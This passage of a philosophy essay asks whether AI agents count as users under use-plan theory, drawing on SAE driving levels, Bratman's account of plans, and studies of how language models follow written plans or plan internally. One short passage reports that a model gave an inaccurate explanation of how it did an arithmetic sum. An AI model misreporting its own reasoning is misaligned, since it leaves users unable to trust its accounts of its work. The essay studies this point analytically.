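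Unlike the parcel robot, which had a complete plan before it moved, the coding agent may never have one, because its sequence of steps is complete only when the work is over, and by then it is a record of what happened. Houkes and Vermaas can accommodate some of this, since they accept that plans leave a good deal open and that skill fills the gaps. One could argue, then, that the user has a very loose plan, "get the bug fixed", and the agent supplies the skill. Driving is a good test of this reply because SAE International has divided the task into layers.

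### Driving, level by level

SAE International distinguishes strategic, tactical and operational parts of driving. The strategic part is deciding whether, when and where to travel, including any points along the way. The tactical part includes planning manoeuvres and signalling, and the operational part is steering, accelerating and braking. Watching for other road users and reacting to them is partly tactical and partly operational.

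The reply about skill works well for the operational part, such as steering, but less well for the tactical part, since deciding to overtake a lorry before the exit is planning in the ordinary sense. And when someone drives herself, the skill that fills the gaps in her plan is at least her own.

SAE International's standard defines the "dynamic driving task" as the tactical and operational parts of driving, excluding the strategic part. It sorts driving systems into six levels according to how much of this task they perform. It also names five human roles: driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant. The roles do not overlap, but one person can take on several in turn during a trip. FAME's *User* (2025), an entry in a European vocabulary for automated transport, still gives these five as the current consensus.

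| Level | What the system performs | Human roles while it is engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained part of the driving task | Driver |
| 1 | Either steering or speed control | Driver, who does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steering and speed control | Driver, who watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | The whole driving task, under limited conditions | Fallback-ready user, who takes over when the system asks |
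| 4 | The whole driving task and the response to failures, under limited conditions | Passenger; also a dispatcher and sometimes a remote assistant if the car is driverless |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human driver could manage | The same as at Level 4 |

Parts of the plan move to the car at different levels of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver still does the monitoring. At Level 3 the car monitors the road and plans its own manoeuvres, and the driver has to be ready to revise the plan. If the car meets a crash scene it cannot handle, it signals the driver to take over and keeps driving for at least a few seconds while she gets ready.

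At Level 4 the car also has to handle its own failures. A driverless car with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and call for help. The car also begins to share the decision about when to disengage. Systems up to Level 3 disengage immediately when the human asks them to, but a Level 4 or Level 5 system may delay.

The goal does not move into the machine at any level of automation. The driving task by definition excludes choosing a destination and a departure time, so even at Level 5 a user enters the destination and the car finds its way there. For a shuttle or a delivery fleet, a dispatcher may set the route, so the person who makes the strategic choices need not be in the car.

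Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, the Russian newspaper's dossier on the SAE levels, reports that Waymo first offered Level 4 taxis in 2020 and that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026. But regulators are already adapting to cars that have passengers and no driver. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the US road safety agency proposed in June 2026 to drop the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls, partly because a passenger might press the pedal and interfere with the driving system. The agency also wants the brake warning light to be visible from every seat, since these cars have no driver's seat.

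### Users and operators

SAE International calls all five of its human roles "users", including a remote assistant working from an office. This is convenient for engineers but hides a difference that matters for use plans. Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) draw this distinction in *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* by defining the boundary of a technical system. They include everything that the system needs to perform its function and that people can design.

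By this test a car is an "incomplete means of transportation", because it cannot take anyone anywhere without a driver. The driver performs a function inside the system, as the engine does, and engineers have to allow for what drivers can do. In the Dutch lecture *Sociotechnische systemen als hybride systemen*, Franssen (2015) calls people in this position *operators*. Since an operator is there to perform a function, a device could in principle perform it instead, as an autopilot does for a pilot.

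A *user* stands outside the system, attributes a function to it and uses it to reach a goal. Engineers can replace the driver with an automatic driver, but Kroes and colleagues write that it would be absurd to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers". Someone who drives her own car to work is part of the transport system as its driver, but also stands outside it as a user who wants to get to work.

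This explains why the human driver seemed such an easy case for use-plan theory. She was both user and operator, and automation separates the two roles by taking over the operator's. The distinction also sorts SAE International's "users" more usefully. Drivers and remote assistants are operators, and a fallback-ready user is an operator on standby. A dispatcher can be an operator or a user. An employee who sends out a fleet of taxis is an operator, because he performs a function in the taxi system. But in one of the standard's examples, an owner sends her Level 5 car to the airport to collect her family. She is plainly a user even though she never gets in, and more clearly one than her relatives, who may have had no part in the plan.

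The line between the operator's work and the machine's is less clear than Kroes and colleagues make it look, because when Level 4 cars have no driver, people in an office still do some of the operator's work. In the standard's example, a car stops because of an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The work is routine enough that AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicles, has published guidance on training and assessing the people who do it.

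Language-model agents put some of that work back on the user. When a coding agent pauses to ask whether it should continue, the person who wanted the bug fixed briefly becomes an operator. Her answer belongs to the operator's role because developers could automate it, but they could not automate her wanting the bug fixed in the same way. Whether a machine could have its own wants or intentions is a separate question, but Kroes and colleagues hold that people can attribute functions to artifacts but not goals, because goals belong to human action. On that view, the goal in the robot's planning problem and the task at the start of the agent's history are the user's goal, written in a form the machine can process.

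They also suggest, more tentatively, that a television nobody is watching may be operating without functioning, since it no longer has a place in anybody's plan. This is hard to accept in the case of agents, because an agent that works overnight while its user sleeps would then have no function until she woke up. It seems better to say that her plan is still under way and that waiting is one of its steps.

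### Instruments inside instruments

Maarten Franssen and Bjørn Jespersen have a notation that shows who stands where. They presented it in 2009, and Franssen (2014), in *Modelling Systems in Technology as Instrumental Systems*, develops it further. An *instrumental system* consists of a user who acts on an object through an instrument, as a person cracks a nut with a nutcracker. In his 2015 lecture, Franssen writes this as

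IT⟨user, CC⟨instrument, object⟩⟩

CC stands for a purely causal relation, the nutcracker pressing on the nut. IT stands for a relation that is both intentional and causal, since the user means to crack the nut and moves the handles. The user has to be someone who can have intentions, and her point of view determines what kind of instrument it is. In a car with a human at the wheel, the driver is the user, and what she acts on is the people she transports:

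IT⟨driver, CC⟨vehicle, passenger⟩⟩

The structure can nest, because an instrument may itself contain a person. A client who hires a driver uses the driver and the vehicle together:

IT⟨client, CC⟨IC⟨driver, vehicle⟩, passenger⟩⟩

Franssen calls the inner pair, driver and vehicle, a *hybrid instrument*. The driver acts on the vehicle intentionally (marked IC), but the client deals with the pair as one thing, mostly by social means such as telling the driver where to go. In the second formula, the driver moves from the user's place into the instrument and so becomes an operator.

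All of Franssen's driving formulas contain a human driver. The smallest change that turns the second one into a driverless taxi is to put the driving system in his place:

IT⟨client, CC⟨CC⟨driving system, vehicle⟩, passenger⟩⟩

IC has become CC, because a piece of software now acts on the vehicle by causal means alone. Someone who thinks that the driving system acts on intentions would leave IC as it was. When a remote assistant steps in, a person returns to the instrument:

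IT⟨client, CC⟨IC⟨remote assistant, CC⟨driving system, vehicle⟩⟩, passenger⟩⟩

A single trip can switch between these two structures whenever the car meets a bag in the road, and the client may never notice.

The notation shows the roles clearly, but not the order of steps or who decided it. In this notation, a lift that carries someone to the third floor would look much like the driverless taxi, although the lift has a fixed set of responses and the taxi plans every manoeuvre. Readers need the formula to identify the user and the list of the plan's parts to see what she still has to plan.

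Franssen adds a warning that applies to both. On his account, an operator's task is to do what the design requires and to rescue the system when the design falls short. He quotes a handbook complaint by Mitchell and Roberts that engineers often think about operators last and leave them whatever the technology cannot do. If so, removing the driver also removes the person who would have noticed a problem nobody had planned for.

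### What the user still does

| Artifact | What it settles during use | What stays in the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Which prewritten branch applies | Choosing a programme, loading, judging the result |
| Adaptive cruise control | Engine power and braking, moment by moment | The rest of the drive, including watching the device |
| Robot with a plan library | Which plan to use and when to try another | Setting the task, judging the result |
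| Classical planner | The order of steps and which listed actions to use | Stating the goal, noticing if circumstances change |
| Language-model agent | Order, branches, means, revisions and often when to stop | Stating the goal, granting access, setting limits, answering the agent's questions, checking the work |
| Level 4 car | Manoeuvres, watching the road, stopping safely after a fault | Destination and departure time, getting in and out, asking the car to stop |

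The user's plan for a language-model agent is longer than her plan for a washing machine, even though the agent decides far more. One added step is granting access. A washing machine doesn't need this step because its engineers fixed its means in advance. An agent chooses its means from whatever it can access, so someone has to decide what that includes before it starts.

Checking the work is also harder. A passenger can see that she has arrived, and wet, grey shirts are easy to spot. A person who asks a model to fix a bug gets a report that the same model wrote about work she did not watch. If she reads only the report, she also leaves it to the machine to judge whether the goal was reached.

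## Whether a machine can count as a user

A woman asks an AI agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon. The agent compares flights, fills in the form on an airline's website and pays with her card. If she had done this herself, she would clearly have used the website, but she never saw it. We could say that the agent used it, or that she used it through the agent. Use-plan theory judges use by the plan the user carries out, so we have to decide who the user is before we can apply its standards.

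### What the role requires

When John dries his hair, he has a goal and beliefs about how to reach it, and he performs certain actions because they are part of his plan. Houkes says that intentional actions express purposefulness and deliberation. A sleepwalker who switches on a hair dryer makes the right movement, but he isn't using the dryer in this sense.

An agent that books a trip for a traveller can meet the goal requirement for being a user, even though the goal is the traveller's. A human secretary who books the trip uses the website, though she has no wish to go to Lisbon herself, and she too has taken on someone else's goal. The requirement depends on whether the goal now guides whoever took it on, not on where it came from.

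The agent also has something like beliefs about means. It has information that the flight leaves at ten past seven, and if the airline's page gave a different time, it would book a different train to the airport. Whether such information amounts to belief is disputed, but it affects what the agent does in some of the ways a belief would.

The hardest requirement is that the plan guide the actions. A series of sensible steps can look planned when it wasn't. Telling the difference requires an account of what a plan does for the person who has it.

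### Bratman's marks of a plan

Michael Bratman, from whom Houkes took the notion of a plan, argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a combination of beliefs and desires. A desire to see Lisbon competes with other desires, but once someone has decided to go, the question is settled and she can make further plans around the trip. People need to settle questions in this way because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. Their plans are usually partial, so someone can decide on Lisbon today and choose a hotel next week.

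On Bratman's account, people who have adopted a plan resist reconsidering it, look for means of carrying it out, and rule out options incompatible with it. Bratman was writing about people, so applying his account to a software agent that books a trip extends it.

Suppose the agent has written itself a list: morning flight on Tuesday, hotel near the venue, train to the airport. While looking at hotels, it sees another flight for twelve euros less. A person who had settled on her flight would normally ignore the offer and reconsider only for a good reason, such as a cancellation. The agent may ignore it too. But the model responds afresh to the whole history at every turn, and unless the developers have added something to the loop, only the words on the list mark the flight as settled. Once the agent has paid for a nonrefundable ticket, its choice of flight is much more stable, but because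 of the ticket rather than the plan.

The agent does better at searching for means. Given the aim of reaching the venue by nine, it looks up the metro, finds that the first train runs too late from the hotel it was considering, and looks for a closer hotel. Bratman expects this of someone with a partial plan, but it doesn't yet show that the plan prompted the search. If someone deleted the line about the venue and the agent still looked up the metro, because trips in its training data usually include a transfer, then the line didn't prompt the search. A fair test has to compare the agent's behavior with and without the plan.

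The last mark concerns conflicts. If the agent has booked a flight home at six on Friday, it shouldn't accept a dinner invitation for seven that evening. It will probably notice the clash if the booking is in its history. But for Bratman, a plan normally keeps the agent from considering the dinner as an option at all. An agent that declines after weighing the dinner against the flight reaches the right result by reconsidering whether to take the flight.

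In 1988 Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack described a design for artificial agents with a filter that screens out options incompatible with existing plans, and an override for options important enough to reconsider. A calendar program that refuses overlapping entries does something similar in a cruder way. So a machine can have these features of planning, or at least something that produces the same behaviour, and the disagreement is about whether that gives it a plan of its own.

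### Agents without intentions

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, denies that a machine counts as a user. In 2020 he proposed that AI systems contain the same components as other sociotechnical systems (people, technical artifacts and institutions, or social rules), plus artificial agents and technical norms, the coded rules that regulate those agents. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe artificial agents as "non-human non-intentional agents" that adapt to inputs from their environment.

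Van de Poel accepts that artificial agents can take over some human roles, such as that of operator, but he doesn't extend this to the role of user. On his view, people act on intentions, whereas anything an artificial agent does is ultimately physical cause and effect, even when it looks intended. He thinks machines probably can't have consciousness, free will or intentionality, at least in the foreseeable future, though he concedes that any particular list of differences between people and machines will be somewhat controversial.

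He counts use plans among institutions, and he holds that artificial agents cannot perceive or follow institutions directly, so somebody must first translate them into code. Taken strictly, this means that no artificial agent, including the airline's website, ever carries out a use plan, though he does not spell this out. At most, such an agent runs a technical norm that matches a use plan.

Van de Poel's view that rules affect artificial agents only causally was easier to accept in 2020 than it is now. The same sentence can now give both a passenger and a language-model agent the airline's rule that the name on a booking must match the passport. It affects both of them causally, the agent as numbers passing through a network and the passenger through her eyes and nerves. Van de Poel's case therefore has to rest on the further claim that an intentional description is correct for the passenger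 and incorrect for the agent.

His support for this claim is partly moral. He wants a vocabulary that keeps human autonomy distinct from whatever autonomy machines have, since otherwise it is hard to say what respect for human autonomy requires. This is a good reason to deny that the agent is a moral agent, but a weaker reason to deny that it is a user. A four-year-old who switches on a lamp uses it, and nobody thinks that this makes her fully responsible for what she does.

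Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers offer a way to acknowledge a machine's influence without calling it an agent. In *Artefacts Without Agency* (2009), they argue that artifacts matter morally because they change a person's "action scheme", the set of actions open to her in a given situation together with how attractive each one is. The travel agent does this when it picks three flights out of eighty and puts one at the top, though the traveller still makes the choice. The idea works less well when the agent simply books a flight, because the traveller's only relevant choice is then to delegate the job, and she makes no choice among flights for the agent to influence.

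If van de Poel is right, the traveller is the website's user and the agent is part of her instrument, like the hired driver in Franssen's formulas but without the driver's intentions. Use-plan theory then still starts from human action, but its standards of rational and proper use apply only to what the traveller planned, which was to hand the job over. That plan may be sensible even if the agent types her date of birth into the field for her passport number. If a person made this mistake, the theory's standards would apply to that person's beliefs and skill and to the instructions they received. When the agent makes it, no user has made a mistake in filling in the form, because no user in the relevant sense filled it in.

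### Roles open to any agent

Houkes, however, remarks that his analysis concerns roles and leaves open which agents play them, which suggests that a machine could be a user. In their 2015 contribution, Houkes and Vermaas say that agents play these roles relative to each other as well as to technical things. On this view, the software in the Lisbon example could be both a user relative to the website and an instrument relative to the traveller, much as a secretary uses the website while serving as a means to her employer's end.

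The remark about roles doesn't settle the dispute, because it allows that any agent may be a user but leaves open what makes something an agent. Functionalism, a family of views in the philosophy of mind, fills this gap. Functionalists define a mental state by what brings it about, how it combines with other states and what behaviour results, not by what it is made of. To believe that rain is coming, for example, is to be in a state that dark clouds tend to produce and that, combined with a wish to stay dry, tends to make one take an umbrella.

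On this view, van de Poel's contrast between causal and intentional explanation fails, because an intention is a cause with a certain role. Bratman's marks of intention describe that role. If some state of the agent makes it stick to the Tuesday flight, look for a way to the airport and reject dinners that conflict with the flight, that state is an intention to take the flight, and the agent is using the website to carry it out.

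John Searle is the best-known opponent of this inference. He argued that a computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form, so a system could give all the right responses without meaning anything by them. On this view, an agent that books a ticket to Lisbon needn't have any thought about Lisbon. Functionalists usually reply that meaning depends on how the whole system connects to the world. They add that an agent whose handling of the word "Lisbon" ends in a valid ticket there is better connected than a program that only answers questions, though this reply hasn't settled the dispute.

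Functionalists face a different difficulty if they set the standard too low. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), argued that a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it, and he accepted that, in a very thin sense, even a thermostat has them. If that were enough for use, the thermostat would be a user of the boiler, almost every control device would be a user of something, and the distinction between users and the things they use would no longer be useful. A thermostat fails Bratman's more demanding standard because it doesn't look for means and has no options to rule out. A functionalist who wants to admit some machines as users would do well to adopt that standard, and whether a given agent qualifies then depends on evidence about that agent.

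If machines could count as users, the theory would have to give up its founding commitment to human beliefs and actions. The agent *a* in the definition of function might then be a program. It is also odd for a user to be an artifact itself, with a function relative to somebody else's plan. But this is a small problem, since the secretary is likewise both a user and somebody else's means.

### Whether written plans govern what follows

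Many agents write out a plan before they start, which makes one part of Bratman's standard easy to test. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave three language models tasks from four collections, two involving websites, one software repair and one simulated household chores. In one condition, the model chose a planning style, wrote a plan, and then acted one step at a time with the plan included in its instructions. A rule-based checker searched the record for each written step and counted the plan as kept if all the steps it could score appeared in the declared order, even if there were extra actions in between.

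Even so, the models followed their plans in only 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. They followed long plans much less often than short ones. On one set of web tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 62 per cent of its shortest plans and 4 per cent of those with more than ten steps. A plan for a trip to Lisbon would easily have ten steps.

In another condition, ordinary program code enforced the plan's structure. For a step-by-step plan, for example, the code made the model perform the current step, look at the outcome and revise the remaining steps if necessary. Success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household chores and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. So the plans were often worth following, but the models often failed to follow them without this enforcement.

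When the code around a language model (its harness) keeps the model to its plan, the commitment comes from a program that engineers wrote, as it does in a washing machine. This makes it hard to call the model a user. One could reply that the agent is the model and the harness together, so a commitment in the harness belongs to the agent. People also rely on diaries and alarm clocks to keep to their plans, so the reply seems fair to me. But it makes the whole program the candidate for user, not the language model alone.

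One of the planning styles goes completely against Bratman's account, in which a person who adopts one plan sets the others aside. The program draws up several rival plans, carries out each of them, and keeps whichever result a judging model prefers. Carrying out every plan worked best on the household chores, which take place in a simulated house that a program can reset, whereas booking Lisbon this way would mean paying for several trips.

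The models in that experiment wrote their own plans. Users more often receive a plan from someone else, and Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined this case in 21,120 runs of a coding agent, using four models and eight variations of the plan. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 1 on three measures:

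- PPC, the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run
- POC, the share of the phases that first appear in the right order
- PPF, which falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan

They combined the three into an overall score for plan compliance:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits without either kind of testing scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or about 0.63 overall.

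Compliance varied considerably by model, and the runs in which the agent received no plan were the most informative. In most of these runs, the model Devstral-small still went through the four standard phases, evidently because its training had given it the same routine. When instructed to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first anyway. Its good score under the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that it was following instructions.

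Other results support the view that the plan guides the models. Every model fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate, which suggests that its influence otherwise fades as the history grows. People also need reminders, though seldom that often. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy bugs and keep closer to the plan on hard ones. A sensible person might do the same, and Bratman never required people to stick to plans whatever happens, so departing from a plan isn't always a failure of commitment.

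Neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models may well follow their plans more closely. In the models that Oota and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested, a written plan tended to influence what the model did without settling it.

### Looking for plans inside the network

A plan need not be written down, since most human plans aren't. Researchers have therefore looked for planning in the internal activity of language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before it wrote any of the second line, patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were present.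 The line ended in "rabbit" by default, but in "habit" when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern.

Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. For a model to count as planning for a later word, some internal pattern must already represent that word. Suppressing the pattern must also change the next token and at least one token on the way, and remove the later word from the output. If the pattern has an effect only immediately before the word appears, the model is improvising. They found that Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised the same couplet. It produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the patterns for "habit" had no effect until just before that word.

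On short programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, and it could switch between the two from one token to the next. In one case of planning, the problem asked for a formula that contains the factor (n + 2), and the model was already representing the 2 when it wrote the formula's first bracket. After the researchers suppressed that representation, the model abandoned the formula and wrote a different program, which failed the tests.

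Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for evidence of planning. A model's representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity is not enough, they argue, because one could also predict the future output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and nobody would say that it plans. In their simplest example, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" only if it already represents "accountant" as the word to come.

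They tried such sentences on models of the Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Only the largest reliably produced "an", but boosting the "accountant" pattern greatly improved the answers of middle-sized models that had failed. Rhyming couplets were harder. The larger models often represented a rhyme early, and changing that representation could change the rhyme, but there was little sign that the models shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. In Bratman's terms, they had something like an end but did little to plan the means.

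Results for other models disagree. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, studied couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, they could read the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the end of the first line, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that activity when it wrote the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters, and effects on both the rhyme and the words before it. Different interventions may explain the disagreement. The evidence in *What's the plan?* comes from pushing a model's activity in a chosen direction, which can show that a rhyme introduced this way can steer a line, but not that the model ordinarily works that way.

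The clearest case comes from a different sort of network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error. Researchers identified the agent's internal representations of where it would go and where it would push the boxes. When they altered these so that the internal plan took a worse route, the agent followed the altered plan. The plan is an ordered series of actions on objects, held in advance, that governs what the agent does next. This is closer to a use plan than a rhyme is, although the objects exist only in a game.

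These experiments make it hard to dismiss talk of machine plans as simply a confusion. But the plans found in them have little in common with arrangements for a trip. Choosing words to reach a rhyme has the structure of fitting means to an end, but only over half a dozen words. Haiku also had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at once, which is more like someone who has narrowed down her options than someone who has made up her mind.

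Van de Poel's classification therefore seems roughly right for the agents in these studies, but for a different reason from his. They fall short of the user's role because their plans only weakly control what they do. Later systems may follow their plans more closely, and a functionalist would then have to call them users, though van de Poel still would not.

### Acting without a plan

The argument so far assumes that human users have plans that govern their actions. Beth Preston thinks they often don't. MacIntyre illustrates Preston's view with a recipe, which may call for a "dash" of salt without specifying the amount, and leaves the cook to judge which steps she can swap. The cook uses the recipe as a guide and improvises around it. Preston objects in particular to accounts, including Houkes and Vermaas's, on which someone first forms a plan and then merely executes it.

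She calls this picture "Centralized Control". According to Allen's review of *A Philosophy of Material Culture*, she argues that its defenders have to explain every unexpected turn by positing another plan, made at the speed of thought. She also thinks that it would be a bad way to act even if people could manage it, because someone who only executed plans could neither cope with surprises nor exploit lucky chances. She compares this to artificial intelligence systems, which were "brittle" because they could not improvise.

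Agents that choose one action, look at the result and then choose the next look very much like they are improvising. Their makers adopted this loop for much the same reason Preston gives for improvisation, which is that circumstances keep changing. If Preston is right that people also lack a governing plan when they do things like make toast, then lacking one no longer separates these agents from human users.

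Houkes and Vermaas can reply that their approach is largely normative. They say it offers a framework for evaluating use, not a theory of how people actually use things. John's seven steps serve to evaluate his use even though he never went through them.

That is a good answer to Preston, but it also allows a machine to count as a user. Someone can reconstruct the Lisbon booking in the same seven steps, from the goal of a flight under budget, through the belief that this website sells one, to the check that a confirmation arrived, and can usefully criticize each step. If a plan only has to appear in the reconstruction, an agent can't be excluded for lacking one in its inner workings. If the plan has to be present in the user, most of the agents tested fail, but so do many people in their everyday activities.

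A defender of the theory could add that reconstruction makes sense only for someone who can give reasons when asked. A person can usually explain why she pressed the switch. AI agents can also give explanations, but not always accurate ones. When Haiku added 36 and 59 and was asked how, it described carrying the one, but its internal activity showed that it had roughly estimated the sum while separately calculating the last digit. People also misreport their reasons, so the difference is one of degree, though perhaps a large one.

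The alternative is to loosen the notion of a plan. The AI researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman contrasted two views of what plans are for, in a passage quoted on akkartik.name (2008), a programmer's weblog. A plan can be a program that the agent simply executes, or a communication that the agent treats as one resource among others while "continually redeciding what to do". The second view fits the cook, and it closely fits the agent loop, where the to-do list is one of many texts in the history. It also changes how to interpret the low scores in the experiments, because an agent that departs from its list may be using it as it should.

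Use-plan theory can accommodate some of this, since it already allows plans to leave much to skill. But if a plan is only one resource among others, it becomes hard to distinguish carrying it out from doing something else while consulting it. The theory needs that distinction because proper use means carrying out a particular, socially privileged plan.

One modest requirement is that a user carries out a plan only if she would have acted differently had the plan been different. This doesn't assume an inner planner, and it applies to people and machines alike. It also distinguishes being guided by a plan from merely acting in agreement with it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, Devstral-small matched the standard plan's phases and their order most closely of the four models, yet it did much the same without the plan. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely, but without the plan it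 usually stopped testing its work and fixed far fewer bugs. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1 depended on the plan more than Devstral-small did.

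## Instructions written for machine users

The agents that Liu and colleagues tested got their plan from someone else, as most users do in use-plan theory. But designers usually communicate plans through handbooks, salespeople and commercials, which are meant for human buyers. A program that has to work with a database or a web form needs a different kind of instructions, which researchers have been working on for about twenty years.

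### Manuals for software agents

In the 2000s, research on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act with some independence, dealt mostly with how agents communicate. Omicini, Ricci and Viroli (2008), in *Artifacts in the A&A meta-model for multi-agent systems*, complained that it had almost ignored the tools agents use. Their "agents and artifacts" model divides programs into *agents*, which control their own course of action, and *artifacts*, such as shared databases, which have no goals of their own and exist for agents to use.

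These definitions are stipulated, so the question of whether a machine can be a user never arises. A program doesn't have to be intelligent to qualify as a user. However, the model doesn't allow for anyone using an agent, because it defines agents as able to refuse requests and as having no controls. This exclusion is now outdated, because people usually have agents in order to use them.

If a designer intends an artifact for agents that can reason, she supplies three descriptions with it:

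- The *function description* covers what an agent can achieve with the artifact. An agent reads it to select an artifact.
- The *operating instructions* give the sequences of actions that work for a given purpose. Omicini and colleagues compare them to the manual for a physical device, and an agent reads them when it makes its plan.
- The *usage interface* lists the single operations, with the inputs each one needs and the signs by which an agent can tell whether it worked.

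For a program that books meeting rooms, the function description might be "reserves a room". The operating instructions might be to check that the room is free, reserve it, and release it if the meeting is cancelled. The usage interface would list "check", "reserve" and "release", each with a room number and a date. Together, these three descriptions come close to a use plan and its goal.

*Agent Interaction Semantics by Timed Operating Instructions* (2005) proposes instructions that a software agent reads to learn which actions it may take at a given time. The surrounding system can also use these instructions to enforce correct behaviour, whereas a hair dryer's leaflet can only warn people not to use the dryer in the shower.

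Designers can also adapt the instructions to the reader. *Signifiers as a First-class Abstraction in Hypermedia Multi-Agent Systems* (Vachtsevanou, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) describes machine-readable cues, or "signifiers", for artifacts on the web. In one example, the cue for a robotic arm specifies a behaviour (closing the gripper), the abilities an agent should have (logging in as an operator) and the situation that should hold (the gripper is open). A cue can also include a measure of its relevance. Each agent sees only the cues that fit its abilities. Vachtsevanou and colleagues thought these cues necessary because existing interface documentation, such as the web standard for describing connected devices, did not relate operations to an agent's goals or to the conditions for acting. That documentation therefore gave only part of a use plan.

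### Tool descriptions and skill files

Language models can read ordinary prose, so designers no longer need a formal notation for all of this. The list of tools that a harness sends to a model typically gives each tool's name, a short description in plain words and the arguments it takes. These correspond to the function description and the usage interface. The list often includes little about the order in which to use the tools. For example, the description of a file-reading tool need not specify when to read a file while fixing a bug. Sang and colleagues describe how developers now train models to decide when and how to call tools, so part of the operating instructions has moved into the training.

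A *skill* is a return to written operating instructions. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, a skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md. The file begins with a name and a description of at most 1,024 characters, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The rest can take any form, but the specification recommends step-by-step instructions, examples and common edge cases. The agent starts with only the names and descriptions. It opens the full file when it chooses a skill, and any further files when it needs them.

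Developers also write *context files*, often called AGENTS.md, with instructions for a whole software project. The harness loads these files at the start of every session, whereas an agent has to choose to use a skill. *Cortex* (2026) treats this difference as more important to a file's cost than the file's wording. Both context files and skills have spread quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills.

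Whoever writes one is a designer in Houkes's sense, even if she has never made a tool.

### A skill for filling in forms

Anthropic's guide to writing skills for its Claude models uses a skill for PDF files as an example. The table combines the example's description with the guide's five steps for filling in a form.

| What the author wrote | Part of the use plan |
|---|---|
| The skill extracts text and tables, fills in forms and merges documents | Goals, each of which needs its own plan |
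| Use it for work on PDF files, or when the user mentions PDFs, forms or document extraction | Conditions of use |
| Copy the checklist and tick off the steps | Monitoring |
| 1. Run a script that finds the form's fields and saves them in a file | Action |
| 2. Add a value for each field to that file | Action, with the details left to the agent |
| 3. Run a script that validates the file, and fix any errors before continuing | Action, condition for going on, and handling of failure |
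| 4. Run a script that fills in the form | Action |
| 5. Run a script that verifies the result, and go back to step 2 if it fails | Monitoring and handling of failure |

The order of the steps matters because an agent can't enter values before it has found the fields, just as a driver has to press the clutch before moving the gear lever. Step 2 is the least specific, since the author doesn't explain where to find somebody's date of birth. The instructions also don't tell the agent to ask the user for missing information, which a human clerk would do without prompting. The last step sets no limit on retries, so if verification keeps failing, the agent keeps going back until the model stops or the harness ends the run.

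The agent runs the scripts without reading them. In its *webapp testing* skill, Anthropic tells the agent not to read a helper script's source code until it has tried running the script, because the code would take up too much of the model's context. Like the coffee drinker who never opens the machine, the agent then has only the author's description of what the script does.

How much to prescribe depends on the task. Anthropic's guide compares Claude to a robot that may be on a narrow bridge between cliffs or in an open field. Changing the structure of a database is like crossing the bridge, so the author should give an exact command and forbid any variation. Reviewing code is like crossing the field, so general directions are enough. Houkes and Vermaas similarly accepted that loose plans often work better than rigid ones. The guide also advises authors to watch Claude use the skill on real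 tasks and then revise the text, as Vermaas and Houkes's designer does at the end of her work.

### Whether the instructions help

Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected for each task. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved. On one task the rate rose from 1.9 to 94.4 per cent. Gains were largest where models lacked specialist procedures. The pass rate rose by 28.8 points in the natural sciences, compared with 11.6 in software engineering. The benchmark probably overstates the benefit of skills somewhat, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skill made no measurable difference.

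Skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs in fifty-four, so chance may explain part of this. But Li and colleagues compared runs with and without the skill and found recurring faults. Some skill authors prescribed a heavier procedure than the job needed. Others displaced a better method that the model would have used by default, or sent the agent to software that it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues trace all of these faults to authors who gave a single correct procedure without saying when it applies or offering a simpler fallback. These authors got the ordered actions right but neglected the conditions of use and the handling of failure.

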